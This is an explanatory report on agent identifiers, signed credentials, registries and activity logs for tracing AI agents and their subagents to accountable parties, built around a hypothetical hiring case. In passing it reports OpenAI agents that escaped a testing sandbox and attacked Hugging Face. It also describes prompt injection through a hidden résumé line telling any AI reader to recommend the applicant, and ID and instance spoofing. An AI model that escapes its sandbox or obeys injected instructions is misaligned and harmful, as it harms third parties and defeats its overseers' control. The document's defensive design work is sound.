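# Agent identifiers and activity logs: proposals and rules for tracing AI agents to accountable parties

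## AI agents, delegation and the need to trace actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools or online services, with limited supervision. A system that works out whom to contact, sends the email and books the meeting is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts an email on request is barely one. Agents now make purchases, run code and send messages on services that their makers do not control. They also create other agents to share the work, and use agents that other companies run.

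It can be hard to establish which agent did something and who answers for it. The supposed attacker of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned out in July 2026 to be a group of OpenAI's agents, as SC Media UK reported in *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Researchers and regulators have proposed two main remedies. An agent identifier is a string that refers to an agent, ideally to one running copy of it. People can attach further information to the identifier, such as the name of a company that answers for the agent. An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions.

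The boundary between AI agents and other AI systems is blurry. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that "agent" has no legal definition, and reports broad agreement only that an agent takes in input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect it. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, so its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023. In their view, a system is more of an agent if it has harder goals, can work in more complex surroundings, copes better with the unexpected and needs less human help.

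### A hiring agent and its delegation chain

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a hiring agent that vendor A built on a language model from lab B and runs for its customers. The employer advertises a job and receives 4,000 applications. The agent creates 40 subagents and gives each 100 applications to read. One subagent calls a background-check agent that vendor C runs. Vendor C's agent mistakenly matches an applicant to somebody else's record. The subagent marks the applicant as unsuitable, and the employer wrongly rejects them.

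The case is invented, but such trouble could realistically happen in hiring. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also uses a hiring agent to show how harm can stay hidden. The agent screens résumés, holds interviews and makes the final decision, and a bias in it could become entrenched before anyone compared enough companies to notice.

At least 42 agents took part in the hiring round that included the rejected application: the one the employer started, its 40 subagents, and vendor C's. Each is an instance, meaning a single running agent with its own user and history. "Vendor A's hiring agent" is the name of a product that hundreds of employers might be running at the same time. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to its first user and to a context window, which is the text available to a model at one time, so a single chat session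 is roughly one instance. The paper notes that instances of the same system can behave differently because users instruct them differently, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. An investigator who knows only the product's name therefore cannot tell the subagent that handled the false match from the 39 that never saw the applicant.

A subagent is an instance that another agent creates to carry out part of a task. An agent might call copies of itself through a programming interface, or train or program a different agent for the job. Each subagent is another thing that can malfunction or be attacked, as Chan and colleagues observe, and stopping an agent may mean stopping its subagents too. Vendor C's agent is not a subagent of the hiring agent, because the subagent called it but did not create it, and vendor A cannot see its inner workings.

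The delegation chain is the sequence from the person or company that set a task, through each agent that passed it on, to the agent that acted. For the background check, the chain runs from the employer to the hiring agent, then to one subagent, then to vendor C's agent. The employer is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agents act.

A task can change as agents pass it along. A recruiter might write, "Find me the fifty strongest candidates and leave out anyone with a serious record." The hiring agent turns that into written instructions for 40 subagents and splits the files among them. One subagent sends vendor C a name and a date of birth, and vendor C's agent sends back an answer, which the subagent reduces to a mark on a list. The hiring agent then merges the 40 lists into one. Neither the recruiter nor vendor C sees what the other sent. Even the hiring agent's first step, interpreting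 the request, is open to dispute, because "a serious record" could mean several things. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts agents with older software, where a button click or a completed form clearly records what the user wanted. An agent has to work out from loose language how much the user has delegated.

Standard protocols exist for both kinds of outside call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Under A2A, as *AI Identity* (2026) describes it, an agent publishes a small file, the Agent Card, that lists its name, address, skills and authentication requirements. The card lets the subagent find vendor C's agent and address it properly, but it does not include the history of the task.

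### Identifying, authenticating, authorising and recording

People often say "agent identity" when they mean one of four different things. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, put separate questions to the industry about each. The call to vendor C shows how they differ:

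- Identification is about which agent is calling. Vendor C receives a string that refers to one of vendor A's subagents.
- Authentication tests whether the string is genuine. Vendor C checks a cryptographic key or some other credential, so that a stranger cannot pose as the subagent.
- Authorisation settles what the caller may do: whether this subagent may order a check on this applicant, for this employer, today.
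- Recording, which NIST treats under auditing, preserves what happened: the details that the subagent sent, the answer that came back and what the subagent did with it.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Flanagan (2026) makes this point about the middle pair in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*: knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. Vendor C needs to know that the request is legitimate, but it may not need the recruiter's name.

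In the hiring case, the first three could all work. The subagent is genuine, its credential is valid and the employer is entitled to order the check, but the match is still false. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) takes authentication and authorisation together. It calls for third parties to be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs. Those three facts would help vendor C decide whether to accept the request, but only a record of the exchange would help the applicant afterwards.

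Records are also inadequate if they don't identify the agent. South reports that when an agent calls a service on a user's behalf, the service often logs the call as if the user had made it. Vendor C's log might then show a request from "the employer" and no trace of an agent. The proposed solution is a credential that names the user and the agent separately, so that the log can show both.

NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the agency is planning a demonstration project. Booth and colleagues limited the first round to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control more. They left external agents from untrusted sources for later, so the project may provide little information about delegation chains that pass between companies with no prior relationship.

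### Who might answer, and what "deployer" means

At least four parties had some influence over the rejection. The employer, as the user, gave the instructions. Vendor A, the hosting company, runs the agent and serves it to users. Lab B is the model developer. Vendor C is the tool provider, although its tool is another agent. A fifth party, the compute provider, may own the machines on which all this ran.

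In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have built a more reliable model. The company operating the assistant could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the harm falls on a party that could not reasonably have prevented it. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, because otherwise nobody has a reason to take precautions. They do not settle which entity it should be.

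A rule or a register can name an accountable party, meaning a person or company answerable for the agent. Accountability differs from liability, because a court might find that the named company did nothing wrong and hold another one liable.

Anyone reading about these duties should watch the word "deployer", which has two meanings. In the research papers it refers to the hosting company: Chan and colleagues define it as the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users. In the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name is the "provider". The same parties therefore change labels between the two literatures:

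| Party in the hiring case | Research papers of 2024 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | User | Deployer |
| Vendor A | Deployer | Provider of the hiring system |
| Lab B | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Vendor C | Tool or service provider | Provider of the background-check system |

A recommendation that "deployers should keep logs" thus applies to vendor A in a research paper but to the employer in a discussion of the Act, which gives logging duties to both providers and deployers. This clash was avoidable, since an alternative wording of the Act used "user" for the party now called the deployer, as Yesiltuna (2026) shows, and "deployer" was almost unknown in EU law before the Act. "Hosting company" is a safer name for the party that runs an agent for others, because it reserves "deployer" for the Act's meaning.

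In the hiring case, the Act's definition also leaves it unclear under whose authority vendor C's system was used. The employer wanted the applicants checked, but vendor A may have chosen vendor C and signed the contract.

### What an investigator would ask

If the applicant complains, an investigator must find out which agent erred, on whose instructions it acted, who holds the record, and who is accountable for the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) includes roughly the first two, stating that investigators need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted.

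The false match came from vendor C's agent, but the mistake may lie elsewhere. The subagent may have sent the wrong date of birth, or treated a "possible match" reported by vendor C's agent as certain. Or every agent may have done as instructed, and the fault lay in an instruction to drop anybody with a match without human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of attribution as simple record keeping when there is a single agent. With several agents, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain afterward, and some failures arise from the interaction between agents, with no single faulty step.

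Some evidence suggests that finding the agent responsible for a failure is hard even with logs. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Those methods are more than a year old, and today's models may do better. Fuller records also seem to help. The same paper cites later work that reported gains of up to 76% when using complete execution traces instead of the agents' outputs alone.

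The investigator needs the recruiter's original sentence and the wording of each instruction that followed, because the subagent acted on text that the hiring agent wrote. An identifier could lead from the subagent back to the hiring agent and the employer, but it would not show whether the hiring agent had passed the request on accurately.

Several parties are likely to hold the records. Chan and colleagues note that a hosting company generally has access to all its agents' outputs and, in principle, all their inputs, though it may choose not to store the inputs to protect users' privacy. A tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. Vendor A can therefore show what the subagent sent and received, if it kept the data, and vendor C can show how its agent arrived at the match. The employer may have only a shortlist, and the applicant, who has a rejection letter, may not know that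 vendor C exists.

Finding the error does not determine who is legally responsible for it. Vendor C's agent might have made the mistake, while the law holds the employer responsible for its decision. Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but says only that knowing who was involved, with what authority, and what they did would "presumably" help. That caution seems right, because identifiers and logs supply facts, and someone must still write rules that attach duties to those facts.

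### Where the proposals came from

OpenAI's 2023 paper already contained most of the idea, which it called attributability. Shavit and colleagues reasoned that the prospect of being traced might deter harms that nobody can prevent in advance, such as a criminal using an agent to run a scam. They suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user behind it. Identification would stay optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but a bank or a tool provider could demand it before a high-stakes transaction. They expected bad actors to forge identifiers, and conceded that the scheme would not help victims who never deal with the agent, such as the target of a hacker who used an agent to help write the attack.

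Two 2024 papers by Alan Chan and co-authors developed this idea. *Visibility into AI Agents* discussed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. *IDs for AI Systems* focused on identifiers for single instances and how a service could verify them. Neither paper called for immediate, universal adoption, and the second recommended only "limited experimentation". It also left the complication of deployer chains for future work. In such a chain, one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to the user. Lab B, vendor A and the employer would form a chain of this kind if lab B hosted the model.

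As of November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale. A year later, the engineers who write internet standards were debating the basics at a meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan, who reported on the meeting, writes that they had not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one instance of it, and asks what a service needs to know when the caller is a subagent.

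## What an agent identifier contains and how it is verified

Vendor C can use the string "7f3c91" only if it can look up which agent the string refers to and check that the caller is that agent and not an impostor. Alan Chan and co-authors worked on both problems in 2024. Later designs have kept much of the contents they proposed for an identifier and have mainly changed how a service checks the identifier.

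### Which outputs, which viewers, which agent

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues left three choices to whoever builds an identifier scheme. One is which outputs carry the identifier. An image can carry a watermark, though a determined user may be able to remove it, and a request to an online service can carry an extra line in its header. A scheme could cover only the most important outputs, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above a set amount. Vendor A, for example, might attach identifiers to emails and to orders for background checks, but not to the hiring agent's working notes on each résumé.

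The designer also has to decide who sees the identifier. For a payment, that could be the bank, the recipient, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or any combination of them. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to spot problems that arise between agents. The rejected applicant could quote the identifier in a complaint if it were printed in the rejection letter, but not if only vendor C received it.

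Designers must also choose how specific an identifier should be. Revealing only that an AI agent was involved is enough to satisfy a law that requires bots to disclose themselves, or to compile statistics on how often agents work in risky settings. An investigator needs an identifier that points to a single instance. Chan and colleagues thought such identifiers might need cryptographic protection like that used in software attestation, where a machine proves which code it is running.

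### The agent card

Chan and colleagues called the information attached to an identifier an "agent card". It has three parts:

- The underlying system: test results, past incidents, training methods and data, and the other models or software that the system depends on. Vendor C might use this to turn away systems that fail its security standards.
- The instance: who or what started it, its goal, its tools and permissions, how long it will run, how many people it can affect, and how easily a human can oversee it.
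- The actors involved: the user, the developers, the compute provider, the tool providers, and any people with whom the agent has interacted. A regulator would use this part to work out whom to hold to account.

Some of these entries are easier to fill in than others. The card would record both the goal the user gave the agent and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. A gap between the two would be worth knowing about, but someone has to judge what the agent appears to be doing. The list of people is awkward because a hiring agent's card could name every applicant the agent had emailed. Chan and colleagues accepted that a fuller card is more intrusive and costs more to compile and analyse, and proposed that the level of detail should rise with the risk of the activity.

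The Agent Card in Google's A2A protocol has a similar name but contains much less information. *AI Identity* notes that operators write these cards themselves. An operator may sign its card to protect it against alteration, but no third party confirms the contents, so a dishonest operator can publish false information.

### An identifier with attributes

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues generalised the card to an ID, which they defined as a container for an identifier and attributes. An attribute is any information that might concern the instance's behaviour, properties, context, or relationships to other instances. The ID can include an attribute directly or link to it.

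Attributes can also apply at different levels. An incident record might cover one instance, everything a user has run, one version of a product, or several versions. A subagent that has existed for four minutes will almost certainly have no incidents on its own record, so vendor C would learn more from the record of vendor A's product.

The paper assumes a simple form for the identifier, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of vendor A's hiring agent share a system identifier, and each has its own instance identifier. If vendor A replaces or fine-tunes the underlying model, the system identifier should change, since the new version may behave differently. Copied and combined instances need further rules, which matter most for subagents.

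Existing labels do part of this job. An API token is a secret string that a service issues to recognise a customer's software, and it identifies a user or device only to that service. If a subagent started flooding vendor C with requests, vendor C could cancel its token, but the next service the subagent contacted could not recognise it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that OAuth tokens, which let software act on a user's account, cannot link a subagent to the agent that created it, and that internet addresses may change or serve several users at once. In a survey that *AI Identity* cites, 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, which would make the 40 subagents all look the same.

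User accounts separate one customer from another, but not the 41 agents one employer is running. A watermark indicates that AI produced a piece of content, but contains no information about the particular system. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a product's tests and limits, covers every instance of that product. Vendor A could put the agent's name in each request, but anyone else could type the same name.

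### A sample ID for the hiring agent

An ID for the hiring agent, with invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Shown to outside services? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `vendorA-hiring-4.2:7f3c91` | Yes |
| Started | 9 March 2026, 08:14 UTC | Yes |
| Hosting company | Vendor A, with a contact for reporting faults | Yes |
| Underlying model | Lab B's model and its version number | Yes |
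| System card | Link to tests and known limits of version 4.2 | Yes |
| Incidents | Link to faults reported in version 4.2 | Yes |
| Ancestor | None: a user started this agent | Yes |
| Descendants | Link to a list of 40 subagent IDs | On request |
| Goal | Shortlist 50 people from 4,000 applications | No |
| Tools | Applicant files, email, background checks | Yes |
| Permissions | May order checks and reject applicants; may not make offers | Only what concerns that service |
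| Human oversight | A recruiter reviews every rejection | Yes |
| User | A reference number that vendor A can match to the employer | Number only |
| Signature | Vendor A's digital signature on the fields above | Yes |

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested that hosting companies start by including the system card, the incident database and the links to ancestors and descendants in the ID. The goal, tools, permissions and oversight come from the agent card. Descendants appear as a link because the subagents do not yet exist when vendor A creates the ID. Each subagent would have its own ID, which would list the hiring agent as its ancestor.

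The right-hand column is an example of what Chan and colleagues call selective disclosure. The text of a goal could expose an employer's plans, and it may be appropriate to tell only public authorities who the user is. This protection is limited because anyone who receives an attribute can pass it on, and a data breach could make the whole ID public.

Vendor A would also have to decide how long to keep the ID available after the agent has stopped. Chan and colleagues don't specify a period, but say the right one may depend on the field and on storage. In recruitment, the ID would have to remain available for months at least, because applicants may not hear about a rejection, let alone dispute it, until long after the 40 subagents have finished.

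### Four conditions and three attacks

Suppose that a subagent asks vendor C for a background check and presents an ID in this format. Chan and colleagues give four conditions that must hold before vendor C can trust the ID to describe the subagent accurately:

1. The ID that arrived is the same as the one its author created.
2. The party named as the author really is the author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that is making the request.
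4. Vendor C trusts the author.

They treat trust in the author as a social problem and set it aside. Each of the other conditions can fail through a particular kind of attack.

Tampering means altering the ID on its way to vendor C, perhaps by adding a permission. The usual protection is TLS, the encryption that web browsers use for secure sites, which makes any change in transit detectable. But TLS protects only one connection at a time. *AI Identity* notes that a request may pass through several machines, and that machines beyond the end of the first encrypted connection cannot see the original caller's identity.

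In ID spoofing, an attacker writes a new ID and claims that it came from vendor A. A digital signature prevents this. Vendor A signs the ID with a private key that only it holds, and vendor C checks the signature with the matching public key. A trusted third party can confirm that the public key belongs to vendor A, much as certificate authorities do for websites. The signature also provides some protection that TLS does not, because it no longer matches if anyone along the route has edited the ID.

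Instance spoofing is harder to stop. A fraudster copies a genuine ID, including its signature, and presents it with requests from a different agent. The signature passes verification because vendor A did sign that text. Vendor C needs proof that the ID belongs to the request it received. For this, Chan and colleagues pointed to C2PA, a standard for recording where digital content came from. C2PA binds a signed record to one piece of content. Binding an ID to an agent's output in the same way would expose a fraudster who moved the ID to another output.

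Newer designs tend to give the agent its own key. In the scheme in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the verifier chooses a message, the agent signs it with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key on file. Someone who knows only the agent's identifier therefore cannot use it, and an old signature cannot be reused as long as the verifier picks a new message each time. *AI Identity* describes tokens that build the same protection into the request. Each use needs a new signature over details such as the address, the time and a number that is never repeated, so a thief who takes the token without the key cannot use it.

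Anyone who copies the key can pass as the agent, and software is easy to copy. If vendor A gave all 40 subagents the same key, vendor C could confirm that one of them was calling, but not which one. *AI Identity* considers special hardware that ties a credential to a protected area of one machine, and concludes that this makes cloning harder but not impossible.

### Verified but false

An ID can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. According to the sample ID, a recruiter reviews every rejection. If the employer stopped those reviews in February, the entry is false, even though vendor A wrote it, nobody altered it, and it belongs to the right agent. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish verifiability from accuracy, and note that an ID's author can make honest mistakes. They cite OpenAI, which had released several versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system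 card. They suggest regular audits.

Auditors can also fail. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because a certificate was most useful to the sites with the most to hide. Certificates for agents could become similarly misleading if they are easy to get and nobody inspects the certifiers.

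Other entries are true when vendor A signs them but become misleading later. For example, an applicant might hide a line in a résumé that instructs any AI reader to recommend them, a trick known as prompt injection. A subagent that obeys the line is working for the applicant, yet its key, signature and ID are unchanged. *AI Identity* says that current methods authenticate the container and not the content. A genuine ID also doesn't show that an agent does its job well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates the credential, which covers who is acting and on what authority, from a profile of how reliable the agent is.

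Chan and colleagues recommend that an ID should not be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation. They warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse an innocent user whose agent's ID had been stolen, and that the user may lack the money or expertise to show where the system failed.

### Where the authors would require IDs

Chan and colleagues would concentrate on services through which an agent directly affects the world. One example is services for large financial transactions, including purchases, share trades and transfers. Another is telephone networks, messaging services and crowdwork platforms, where an agent could persuade people to act for it and so do far more than it could alone. Even for these services, they prefer mild pressure, such as limiting how many requests a service accepts from an agent without an ID rather than blocking the agent.

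*Visibility into AI Agents* proposed similar limits. Chan and colleagues gave priority to risky tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and to business use over personal use. As an alternative to refusing service, they suggested that a court or regulator could consider whether a user had adopted identifiers when deciding liability.

They opposed a universal rule for several reasons. IDs are a burden to implement, particularly for people who run agents without a hosting company. They also threaten privacy. Even if an ID names no one, the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal its user, and a hosting company's table matching IDs to accounts would attract hackers and overreaching governments. Companies could track an ID across sites, as they do with cookies, and then try to influence the agent's purchases. Services might score users by their agents' records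 and unfairly exclude some users. If agents came to deal only with other agents that carried IDs, people would have little choice but to accept these problems.

These objections seem strong against IDs for an agent that looks up train times, but much weaker in recruitment. The hiring agent emails applicants, so it falls under the paper's second example. A background check can lose someone a job, so vendor C would have good reason to ask for an ID before running one, even though the check is neither a payment nor a message.

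Even a narrow requirement is hard to enforce. Chan and colleagues observe that a service used by both agents and ordinary programs cannot easily insist on IDs, because ordinary programs have none. Tests that tell agents from other software might serve as a stopgap. *AI Identity* also objects that strict rules are unfair because they favour companies that can afford identity systems, whether or not their agents are safer, over hobbyists and open-source projects. It suggests research into requiring strong credentials only at high-risk points, which is close to what the 2024 papers concluded.

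### Changes since 2024

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* divided the contents of the ID among three systems. Chan and colleagues kept the ID as the container that identifies an instance. They moved claims about the agent into certification, which covers making, checking and revoking them, and the link to a legal person into identity binding. The division is sensible because the claims come from different parties and go out of date at different speeds. An outside auditor could certify that a recruiter reviews every rejection, and withdraw the certificate if the reviews stopped, without changing the agent's ID. The paper does not settle who should make each claim or how a service can tell that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with.

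It also discusses attackers in more detail. If records of activity under an ID leaked, a criminal could pick out the most valuable agents, see which websites they visit, and plant hidden instructions on those sites.

Several later proposals derive the identifier from the agent's key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) gives each agent a public and a private key, and the agent's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of the public key, a fixed-length fingerprint. Nobody can choose an identifier, and using another agent's requires that agent's private key. An organisation refuses any request that comes without a key before its own agents start work. The drawback is that a human reader can't connect the hash to anything without a separate certificate, whereas an identifier such as `vendorA-hiring-4.2` at least includes a product name.

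*InterSAGE* (2026) adds permissions through an "Agent Identity Card", signed by a central registry, that links the identifier and public key to the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. Vendor C could then refuse a request that exceeds those permissions, even from a genuine agent that somebody had hijacked. The identifier derives from the developer, the code package and the setting in which the agent runs, so it seems to describe a deployment more than a single session with one user.

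*Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that keys do not guarantee who is operating an agent or that its code is unchanged. It proposes using the program as the identity, with a cryptographic proof that this program did the work. *AI Identity* describes a related scheme that includes a fingerprint of the model in the identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Either approach would catch a vendor that secretly swapped models, but not the résumé with the hidden instruction, because that attack changes neither the program nor the model.

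Large companies now use simpler versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, found that work on agent infrastructure had converged most on attribution. Its companion report recommends credentials that cover a limited set of actions, expire, and cannot be transferred between agents. Google Cloud ties agents' credentials to a trusted running environment, so a stolen credential does not work elsewhere. An agent should have to be verified again when its underlying model changes. The 2024 papers treated the ID mostly as a label that stays with an instance, but permanent credentials are impractical for subagents that may last only minutes.

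OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends, and Web Bot Auth, a system from the internet company Cloudflare, checks such signatures against published keys. This exposes an impostor who only types in a well-known agent's name. But a key that covers a whole product corresponds to just the part of the identifier before the colon, so a service would need something more to tell one user's session from another's.

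A valid signature does not even prove that an AI agent is present. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that an ordinary script can use a verified agent's identity and could flood a service with junk requests at almost no cost. They propose a reversed CAPTCHA, a test that language models pass easily and simple programs should fail. The service fills a long story template with random names and facts, asks a question about the story, and checks the reply against a precomputed answer. Eight language models got 96.5% of the answers right, using an average of 1,647 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The test depends on keeping the templates secret, and a script's owner could still pay for a language model to answer, though each junk request would then cost more.

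## Linking an agent to an accountable person or company

In the sample ID, the entry for the user is only a reference number. An investigator can use it to identify the user if somebody has kept the matching name and will disclose it for a good reason. Proposals differ mainly in whether the name comes from the hosting company, an outside registry, or the user, who signs a credential for the agent to carry.

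*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring agents, scoring their reputations and restricting what they can do are useful but don't give a harmed person a legal remedy. A remedy requires a reliable way to trace the action to an agent, and the agent to a specific legal person. Keys and signatures cover only the first step, tracing the action to an agent.

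### The hosting company's private table

Vendor A already has most of what it needs to keep such a record itself. The employer opens an account and gives a company name, an email address and a payment method. When a recruiter starts the hiring agent, vendor A's system creates instance `7f3c91` and saves that identifier, the account, the recruiter's login and the time in a database row. The agent's requests to vendor C contain the identifier but not the employer's name. If vendor C complains about a request, vendor A looks up the row and can warn the employer, suspend its account or give its name to the authorities.

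Vendor C learns only that the request came from a customer of vendor A, and whom to contact. An investigator can get the account record by asking vendor A or obtaining a court order. How much the record reveals depends on what vendor A checked at sign-up. A company that pays by invoice is easy to find, while a free account may lead only to a disposable email address.

An agent's vendor could also tell services which user the agent represents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* encourages this but finds the usual methods insecure, because the vendor just writes the user's details into each request, and the service can't verify them. It suggests that vendors act as OpenID providers, like the services behind "log in with Google" buttons, and issue statements about the user that other services can check.

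One weakness is that the company keeping the table may itself be at fault, and would then decide how long to store evidence against itself. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a dozen US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). They presumably asked because OpenAI held much of the evidence.

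An accurate table can also mislead. If the recruiter lends the login to a friend, who uses the hiring agent to screen candidates for another business, every row then points to the wrong company. The same happens if someone steals the password, except that the employer is then a victim. An agent that somebody runs on their own computer, using a model that anyone can download, has no hosting company and so no table.

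### A registry that knows the principal

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) would have a third party keep the name. Their proposal came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI labs, regulators, standards bodies and industry. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its principal, a legal person.
2. The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), which does not reveal who the principal is.
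3. The agent shows the PPID to a service, and the service decides how much to check.
4. If something goes wrong, the service or another party asks the registry to trace the PPID to the principal.

Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to the owner through a register. The comparison is imperfect because a car has the same plate on every road, while "pairwise" in identity systems normally means that each service sees a different identifier for the same party. Vendor C and a job board could not then tell from their identifiers that they were dealing with the same employer.

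The registry also stores an "agent profile", which has much the same contents as Chan and colleagues' agent card. Its bill of materials lists the underlying models, their evaluations and the company that provides the agent. The profile also names the principal and whoever approved the agent's permissions. A service would query the registry for only the parts it needs.

A service could choose to ignore identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or ask for particular entries in the profile. A timetable website might ask for nothing, while vendor C might want confirmation that the employer had authorised background checks. Services that open bank accounts or synthesise biological materials could demand more.

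The most sensitive data could be held in escrow by a neutral third party, which would release all or part of it only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm. An investigator could then obtain the employer's name and the authorisation even if vendor A had lost its records, but the applicant could not obtain them directly. In their own system, a Chinese state register, He and colleagues accept the same drawback, since victims can find out who is responsible only by starting a lawful tracing process. They argue that private tracing would also help the companies and snoops that the system should keep out.

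Hadfield and colleagues say their scheme needs no new law or public body because industry could start with existing and proposed standards. It could therefore launch quickly, but without a law, it is unclear what would oblige a registry to keep its records, answer a justified request or refuse an improper one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law should require agents to register and show credentials before economically significant actions, and require businesses to check them, much as banks check their customers. Businesses that failed to check might share liability. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. Some compulsion seems necessary, since a voluntary registry would mostly attract companies that are already easy to trace.

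### Copies, straw principals and shell companies

People can fork an agent into separate versions, clone it or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want a protocol to track each agent's ancestry and authorisations, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't specify how the protocol would work. If vendor A clones a well-tuned hiring agent for a second employer, the clone must not keep the first employer's PPID. If two employers merge and vendor A combines their agents, somebody has to decide which permissions the combined agent keeps.

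*Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that central registration is unlikely to keep up with AI agents. A central registrar needs everyone's trust and a lasting address for each agent, but agents are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms whose operators don't trust one another. The paper favors identifiers derived from an agent's own key, combined with a time-limited delegation from a human who is accountable for the agent.

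He and colleagues describe a compromise in which a person proves their identity once and then registers each agent's key in a short extra step. The drawback is that anyone who passes the check once can register any number of agents.

That helps fraudsters who use a straw principal, meaning a real person who lends, sells or loses their identity to someone else. A fraudster could pay a student to pass the identity check and then run hundreds of agents in the student's name. He and colleagues expect this, because every real-name registration scheme has created a black market in verified accounts. The trace would work as designed but end at the student, who in their terms is a "definite" principal but may not be responsible.

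A fraudster can also hide behind a shell company with no assets and a nominal director, even if the registry reports the company's name correctly. *How to Count AIs* proposes that agents act through a registered company called an "A-corp". The other party would see the company's name, and investigators could also demand the identity of the human principal behind it. This would stop a trace from ending at an empty company, although the human could also be a straw principal, standing in for the fraudster.

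### A credential signed by the user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* starts with the user's permission. The recruiter logs in to an OpenID provider, which issues an ID token with information about the recruiter, as it would for an ordinary website login. The recruiter, or vendor A in the background, then registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains its identifier and perhaps its abilities and limits.

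The new element is a delegation token, which the recruiter signs. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It can also list what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the recruiter has withdrawn it.

Vendor C verifies all this before it runs the background check. It learns which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits, which is more than a PPID alone would reveal. Verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed claims, would let the recruiter disclose only some of these details. An investigator gets evidence that the recruiter cannot easily disown, whereas with the private table the investigator must rely on vendor A's statement that the recruiter's account started the agent.

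But the recruiter's signature is only as useful as the permissions it covers, and ordinary software can't enforce an instruction as vague as "Leave out anyone with a serious record." The paper proposes that a language model turn such instructions into formal rules about files, tools and services, which the user then reviews. One rule might allow up to 200 checks with vendor C for this vacancy until 31 March. Rules could also stop the agent from opening payroll files, but not from misjudging what counts as a serious record. Users may also miss errors in the rules the model writes, or approve requests without reading them if the system asks too often.

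Someone who steals the token and the agent's key can use them until the token expires or the recruiter revokes it. An investigator would find the recruiter's genuine signature attached to a fraudulent request. Narrow permissions and short expiry times limit the damage, but they do less against borrowing, where the recruiter willingly signs and then lets an outsider instruct the agent.

### Agents that outlive their authorisation

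The scheme builds on OAuth 2.0, whose designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline. That suits an agent that reads applications overnight, but a credential can also remain valid after the person who granted it leaves the company. If the recruiter starts a two-week task on Monday and leaves on Wednesday, the agent may still have access for the rest of the task.

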